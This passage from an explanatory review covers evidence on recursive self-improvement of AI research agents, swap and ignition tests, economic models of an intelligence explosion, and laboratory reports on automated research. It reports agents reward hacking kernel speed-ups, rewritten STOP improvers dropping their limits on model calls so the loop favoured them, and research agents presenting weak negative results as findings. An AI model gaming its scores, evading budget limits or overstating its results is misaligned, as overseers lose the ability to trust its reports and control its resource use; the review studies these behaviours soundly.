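| MLE-Bench | 22 machine learning competitions | 3 | Version 47 |
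| FML-Bench | 18 problems in research codebases | 3 | Version 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 weather-forecasting program | 3 | Version 47 |

Both evolved versions beat version 0 on all four benchmarks, and version 85 matched or beat the human-built agent on each. These results are good evidence that the agent improved. The evidence that it kept improving after step 47 is weaker, because version 85 beat version 47 on only two of the four benchmarks.

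The weather result is striking because the task was unlike any used in development. Both evolved versions found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's calculations in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. But this was a single task, and it may have happened to suit the new search method.

Version 0 always builds on its highest-scoring solution and puts its full history into many of its prompts. Version 85 divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also summarises its history, which made prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

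Some additions did less. One was a rule to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, but it never changed the choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs. Another repaired a scoring script that had marked a whole task as failed whenever one test case failed. That repair was useful, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research, and it cannot explain the gains on the four separate benchmarks.

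Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task not used in the search. Each agent wrote faster versions of kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three neural networks to measure how much of the speed-up remained. Across 38 kernel-network pairs, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for version 0, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

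These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, although results for the same kernel in different networks are not independent. Version 85's lead over the human-built agent is only three pairs and could easily be luck. The fall from 21 to 12 is still encouraging because the grade did not directly reward it. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused it.

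This leaves open whether an improved agent makes better improvements, because the human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout. It edited each accepted version in turn and never handed the editing over to one of them.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues then let version 47 drive the outer loop. They call this an ignition test, because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if an agent drives the loop better than the agent that produced it. There was some reason to hope for this, since both loops edit code to raise a score and a better way of searching could help in either one.

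The test had two arms, both starting with version 47 as the agent to improve. Version 47 drove the outer loop in one arm, and the human-built agent drove it in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 when version 47 drove the loop and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. Version 47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive and say only that version 47 was not obviously worse at driving the loop.

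Three runs per arm could have missed a substantial difference. Suppose that final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, an invented figure. By the usual formula, three runs per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 0.023 or more, which is nearly a third of the gain from the whole eight-day search. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take 16 runs per arm. At the original pace of about four days for 50 steps, those 32 runs would take about 128 days if run one after another.

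The final grades may also be a poor measure of the difference. If 0.78 is close to the best Gemini 3 Flash can do on these tasks, a better improver would reach the same level as a worse one, only sooner. The averages fit this pattern, but three runs per arm are too few to confirm it. The grades come from the development tasks, and Srikanth and colleagues did not test the final agents on the held-out benchmarks because they considered it too expensive.

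Version 47 was also compared with a strong baseline, a human-built agent that took two years to engineer. The search began with version 0, which was much simpler than that agent. It could therefore have made version 47 a far better improver than version 0 and still only have matched the human-built agent. Running the outer loop with version 0 would show whether the search had improved the agent's ability to improve other agents.

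### Two swap tests that found a gain

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran a much cheaper test several years earlier. Their improver is a short program that takes a solution to some task, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They measured an improver I by the average quality of the solutions it produces:

quality(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s))

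Here s is the initial solution to a task and u is the function that scores solutions. Because the improver is itself a program with a score, it can work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(quality, Iₜ₋₁)

Every version of the improver starts from the same initial solutions, so this measurement includes a swap test. The main task was to predict labels for ten-bit strings. Each label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some training labels are wrong.

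With GPT-4, average quality on unseen examples across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5, it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed edits, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to short solutions but broke the improver's longer code. Quality also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, because most of its edits were small and harmless.

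Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers from GPT-4, after four rounds, and tried it on five new tasks:

| Task | Initial solution | After the original improver | After the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (logic) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (graphs) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
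| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The later improver did better on all five tasks. The researchers had picked it for its strong score on the original task, so luck in that score would not explain these gains. This is clear evidence that GPT-4 could write a better improver than the one it was given, at least for small algorithmic problems. However, the original improver was very simple, and the language model never changed.

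These results concern how well an improver improves solutions to tasks. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at this without getting better at improving itself. They could have tested self-improvement by having the original and later improvers each rewrite a copy of the same improver, then comparing the rewrites. The ignition test comes closer to this because its improvers, which are research agents themselves, had to produce better research agents.

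STOP also shows why something outside the improver must enforce the budget. Rewritten improvers often dropped the stated limits on language model calls. When nothing enforced those limits, programs that ignored them scored higher, so the loop favoured those programs. In a swap test, an improver like this could win just by making more calls.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the second positive result. Its system can generate training data from its own experience, edit the harness, or train the model. One controller chooses the order of these steps and rewrites the instructions for each. After a full round, a higher-level controller revises the policy the first one uses to make its choices.

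The model being improved plays every role in the loop, so training it changes both the system and the improver. Rising scores in a single run therefore could not show which change was responsible. As Chen and colleagues describe the swap test, Tan and colleagues made two copies of one released system and kept the budget and test data the same. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2.

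The updated improver's gain was nearly 50% larger, and this time the difference cannot come from the starting system. It could still be due to chance, because two copies could differ by 2.3 points through ordinary variation between runs. The test also covered only one starting system, on code and science tasks that a program can mark. Repeating it from several starting systems would show whether the advantage is general.

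### What *Hyperagents* compared

*Hyperagents* is harder to classify because it includes several comparisons that test different things. Its system combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including its own code.

The first comparison was between this system and a version in which the original meta agent made every change. Each had five runs of 100 rounds on two kinds of work, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The median held-out scores were:

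| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta agent can change | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Letting the meta agent change helped a great deal. But the starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because the test could not read the format of its answers. Any edit that fixed the format could raise the score sharply, whichever meta agent made it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which runs included that fix. The system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant.

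The second experiment tested whether meta agents from these runs would help in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better task agent and could not change during the test. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero over the starting task agent's score on held-out problems, while the transferred meta agents made substantial gains.

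However, the researchers had transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. The original meta agent began with a task agent that could not produce readable grades, while a transferred meta agent began with one that had already been improved over many rounds. Subtracting the starting score does not make the two task agents equally easy to improve, as the example of states A and B shows. Chen and colleagues therefore do not count this experiment as a swap test.

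Some evidence suggests that the gains came from the meta agent. Programs transferred from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also included their evolved task agents, yet they gained almost nothing. A version of *Hyperagents* dated November 2026 also reports an experiment that separates the two parts and attributes nearly all of the benefit to the transferred meta agent. If both sides of that experiment began with the same task agent and had equal budgets, it is a swap test across fields with a positive result. The meta agents had developed features that could plausibly help in any field, such as a lasting memory and a record of how each version performed.

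### How often do researchers run this test?

To find out how common such tests are, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a public archive of research papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 114 eligible studies, 90 describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, and 26 of these claim a better improver. The 26 report the following comparisons:

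| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with equal budgets | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated equal budget | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one, over a full run | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 26 papers, 23 report something related to the claim, but only 4 report the test that isolates it. STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four. In the third, the later improver, a learned procedure for updating an agent's skills, did better than the initial procedure on the same skill. The fourth compared two generations of a model as improvers, and the later generation did better. But model judges graded its gains, and results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat, so a bias shared by the judges could explain its apparent advantage.

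The proposed system did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons. The high rate may partly reflect which results researchers choose to publish. AIDE² is not among the 26 because Srikanth and colleagues do not claim that their test showed a better improver.

Only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) ran the full loop at least twice and tested each outcome outside the development tasks, while 73% report a single run or do not give the number of runs. A positive swap test in one of the latter studies could be due to an unusually lucky run that produced the later improver.

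An AI assistant made the first pass through the papers for the census, and no person checked most of its entries individually. A human coder who independently read a random sample of 30 studies disagreed with the assistant on 177 entries, and a third reader sided with the human on 174 of them. In the sample, 14% of the studies tested repeated runs, compared with 25% of the other studies, though this difference could be due to chance. The counts of swap tests are more reliable because a human coder checked every study that claimed a better improver. But people can still disagree about whether two budgets were equal, and reclassifying one or two studies would change a count of four considerably.

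The search also covered only one archive and relied on a label, so it would miss, for example, a swap test in a paper that calls its method meta-learning or automated machine learning. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 well-known works on self-improvement, 18 of them from outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had run a swap test with equal budgets. This suggests that the gap is not limited to papers that use the label, although the 20 works were not a random sample. Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that systems have improved how they produce updates only "in limited settings".

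When a study does not report a test, Chen and colleagues record the test as absent rather than failed. The 19 studies with an incomplete swap test or some other comparison may well have built better improvers, and the three with no comparison may have too. Many of these papers are also very new, since 64 of the 90 appeared from September 2026 onwards. The ignition test shows how many resources a good swap test can require when each candidate is a research agent, but this is a weaker excuse for omitting the test on smaller systems. STOP's programs could be scored quickly, and its researchers compared the improvers from every round.

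A swap test would be evidence of failure if the later improver did worse, or if there were enough runs to rule out any worthwhile advantage. In STOP, the later improvers did worse on average than the initial one when the model was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The ignition test had only three runs per arm, too few to rule out that either agent is appreciably better.

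## What would make the gains compound, and what limits them?

A swap test can show that a later improver is better than an earlier one. For gains to compound, improvers must keep getting better, and quickly enough to make up for the easiest improvements being found first. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, answer that the explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something else it needs.

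### When does growth speed up?

Economists have a simple model of research that helps here:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

A is the capability of the system, R is the amount of research that goes into improving it, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent a measures the returns to research. If a is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate, and if a is 0.5, doubling the research raises the growth rate by 41%. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as capability rises.

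If a fixed number of people do all the research, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. In Good's argument the machines do the research, so R depends on A. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b). Growth then accelerates when a is larger than b and slows when it is smaller. Suppose that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months:

| Case | a | b | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
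|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Slowing | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |

If the accelerating case continued unchanged, capability would become infinite after 41 months. No real system can have infinite capability, so at some point a must fall or b must rise. The dispute is over how far capability could rise before then.

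### Doubling the speed of a small model

The reported figures from Karpathy's autoresearch run on nanochat allow a rough calculation. The average kept change made training 0.58% faster, and the loop ran about 35 trials for each change it kept. If that yield stayed constant, doubling the training speed would take:

ln 2 / ln 1.0058 ≈ 120 kept changes

120 × 35 = 4,200 trials

At five minutes each, those trials take 350 hours, or about 15 days.

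The yield will probably fall, and even a small decline can limit the total speedup. If each kept change gave a gain 1% smaller than the one before (0.58%, then 0.574%, and so on), training would never become more than about 1.78 times as fast, however many trials the loop ran.

Alternatively, the gains might stay the same size but take more trials to find. Whether the search slows down then depends on whether the trials get quicker. Once training is twice as fast, a trial might need only 2.5 minutes to reach the same point. The table shows three possibilities, with the trial length halved after each doubling:

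| Trials needed for each further doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 350 hours | 175 hours | 88 hours |
| 1.5 times as many | 350 hours | 263 hours | 197 hours |
| 3 times as many | 350 hours | 525 hours | 788 hours |

The factors 1.5 and 3 come from a similar example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson. The tipping point in both examples is a factor of 2. In the example here, though, the search speeds up only because each test takes less compute. The agent that proposes the changes does not improve, and if it thinks for a few minutes before each trial, that time stays the same.

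### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. Progress would speed up at first because the copies would add so many researchers. It would keep accelerating only if the returns to research effort were high enough.

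They measure this by how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of total research effort. In the growth model, this number is a/b, so the threshold is 1. To estimate it, they compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

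These figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, so Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the researchers in their scenario do not. That range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

Software could still improve quickly even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling after full automation takes one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days with returns of 3. With returns of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the five doublings would still make software about 30 times better in under a year.

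Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence preliminary.

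### Ideas get harder to find

History outside AI suggests that gains will slow. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours of work on each 1% speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun, and contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

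Gains could still compound even as ideas get harder to find, because in Good's argument the number of researchers also grows. Estimates of returns already account for both effects. Computer chips, for example, became much harder to improve, but their performance per dollar kept doubling. Davidson estimates that each doubling of research spending on hardware produced about seven doublings in performance, though he thinks this figure may be somewhat too high.

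However, past returns may be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson point out that each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms at a new scale. Without new scales, the easy ideas could run out sooner. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents which optimise algorithms on their own may quickly reach diminishing returns.

### Experiments need computing power

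A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same processors as before could think of many more experiments than it could run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, expresses this objection with a standard formula for production. Let L be research labour and K computing power, both equal to 1 today. The pace of progress is:

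Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each needs the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ):

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10.4 times | 32 times |
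| 0 | 31.6 times | None |

One estimate for US manufacturing puts ρ at −0.4. If AI research were the same, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of less than six, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about 2, and applying them here means extrapolating to a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The reply he roughly ranks as strongest is that some ways of improving AI, such as work on harnesses, may not need experiments that use a lot of compute, and only one such route has to succeed. He also argues that progress depends on the number of experiments, and that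 better algorithms allow more experiments on the same processors.

Davidson disputes the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. He argues that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms kept improving. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, without more hardware, one year of software progress could match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. This estimate is a personal judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

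Even without a hard ceiling, fixed hardware could stop acceleration. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in AI research. Doubling labour alone then multiplies total research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This would reduce returns to about a third of their previous value, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold. But if the computing power needed for experiments falls as fast as algorithms improve, research input can double again and returns are not reduced.

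Much depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the largest training runs grow. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available rule out a software-only intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to those runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

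Computing power may also limit what a better algorithm can do once someone has found it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing. Real algorithms don't hit such a sharp limit, but past progress has helped large training runs most, so gains could shrink if those runs stopped growing.

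Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable systems earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this cycle of revenue and chip purchases as a separate feedback loop. It can sustain acceleration when software improvements alone cannot, but it depends on construction, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

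### Training and testing take time

An improvement cannot help with research until it is in use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop using this delay, the size of the gain and the growing difficulty of further progress. For a new language model, most of the delay may be training, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Suppose each generation takes two months of research and three months of training. If AI made the research instant, a generation would still take three months, so progress would be only 1.67 times as fast.

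Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, they could cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain to use on a larger model. They could also improve an existing model after its main training. Harness changes involve hardly any delay, because a new prompt or tool works as soon as the loop keeps it. Neither Eth and Davidson nor Chan and colleagues claim to know how far these methods can go.

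As an improver's gains get smaller, it needs more test runs to confirm each one. When scores vary between runs by 3 points, detecting a 1-point gain takes 142 runs of each version, and detecting a half-point gain takes 565. Loops can run these tests in parallel to save time, but then computing power becomes the limit. Testing the improver itself is even slower, as the ignition test of AIDE² showed.

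### Some steps still need people

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and agents can do 90 of them. If the agents finish their part in one hour, the project takes 11 hours, which is about nine times as fast. Even faster agents could never make the project more than ten times as fast, because people still need 10 hours for their part.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that acceleration requires agents to need less computing power and also to become able to do more tasks. If they only need less computing power, the tasks they cannot do limit overall progress. If they only become able to do more tasks, the same computing power is spread across more tasks, leaving fewer agents for each. The two improvements can support each other, since more efficient agents provide the labour for newly automated tasks.

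Partial automation also frees people to spend all their time on the remaining steps. Automation keeps spreading to more steps, so one that needs a person this year may not next year. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They note, however, that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

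Whether gains compound may depend on who or what chooses the work. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### A fixed model or task has a ceiling

Some improvements have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a processor at 50% efficiency, which research can make at most twice as efficient. A loop that improves one part of a system can also leave another part as the bottleneck. If training spends 50 hours on each of two steps, making one of them instant only halves the total time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of the work than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that fade.

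Harness search with a fixed language model has the same problem. The usual response is to change the model too, or to work on whichever part now limits the system. Eth and Davidson also see no reason for the ultimate limit to lie just above human ability. They expect the first systems that can do all AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

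Training data could also limit the gains. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks. AI research has many such checks, but fields such as biology often need slow, expensive experiments. AI systems might therefore become very good at improving algorithms without advancing as quickly elsewhere.

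### What the formal limits prove

Mathematical proofs about self-improving agents usually concern what an agent can know for certain, rather than how far it can improve. The Gödel machine, for instance, must skip useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a more recent result about an agent that learns a rule from a teacher. The agent must determine when it can stop asking questions and still be right about every future input.

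In one of Lu's examples, the teacher labels whole numbers according to their last three binary digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the labels 0, 1 and 1. These labels fit a rule that gives 1 when the last two digits differ, but they also fit a rule that gives 1 when the third digit from the right is 1. The two rules give different labels for the number 1, so passing three tests does not show which rule is right. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule remains. The agent can be sure of this because it started with a correct description of all the rules the teacher might be using.

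Lu proves that no general procedure can work out the description it needs from arbitrary programs. Such a procedure would solve a version of the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which is known to be impossible. The result assumes that the teacher never errs, the procedure must handle every possible program, and the agent must be right about every input. It ignores limits on time and memory.

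An agent that can tolerate a few mistakes can stop asking much more easily. In experiments where unusual inputs were rare, a statistical test with a 2% error target let the agent stop in 91% of trials, while waiting for proof from the same kind of random examples let it stop in only 5%. Lu says the theory doesn't limit how much or how fast agents can improve in practice. But it does mean that an agent cannot in general certify its successors as perfect just by running more tests.

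### How strong is the feedback now?

Eth and Davidson consider a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough today, while people still do much of the work. Acceleration sustains itself, without more hardware or more people, if the product of three effects is greater than 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

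They estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year and that research effort has also tripled, so the returns to research are about 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For growth to accelerate, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

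To see how close recent models have come, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is a gain of 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

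The estimate could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. But one of the estimates they list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The figure for the latest models could also be much higher than the average over 16 points.

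In a July METR note about an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the extra hardware that AI revenue pays for.

### What the laboratories report

Most evidence about automation inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. As Chan and colleagues recount, Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says that Claude led 1% of its research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the figure for research and development.

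Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, everything would finish only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with work it does not lead, but some of that help may go into code or experiments that matter little.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

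OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much research work OpenAI gives to agents, but not how much the agents contribute to better models.

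No laboratory reports all the numbers needed to check these claims. Sarma and colleagues note that companies do not systematically disclose how much research they have automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Individual announcements are also hard to check. OpenAI said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page safety and capability report for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this work.

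### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work without an automatic score. The main research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, further credits for processors and full web access to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

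The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. They then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

More resources would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of the language model budget unspent. Over dozens of revisions, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems that human reviewers later did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

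Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures. The problems are therefore unlikely to come from one model or harness. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The tests also predate GPT-6.

A loop with a reliable score can keep going despite the agent's poor judgement, because the keep rule discards most of the bad ideas. In these tests, the agents had to decide for themselves which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. If AI systems remain weak at such decisions, they could still speed up the parts of research that a program can score, while people continue to choose the questions.
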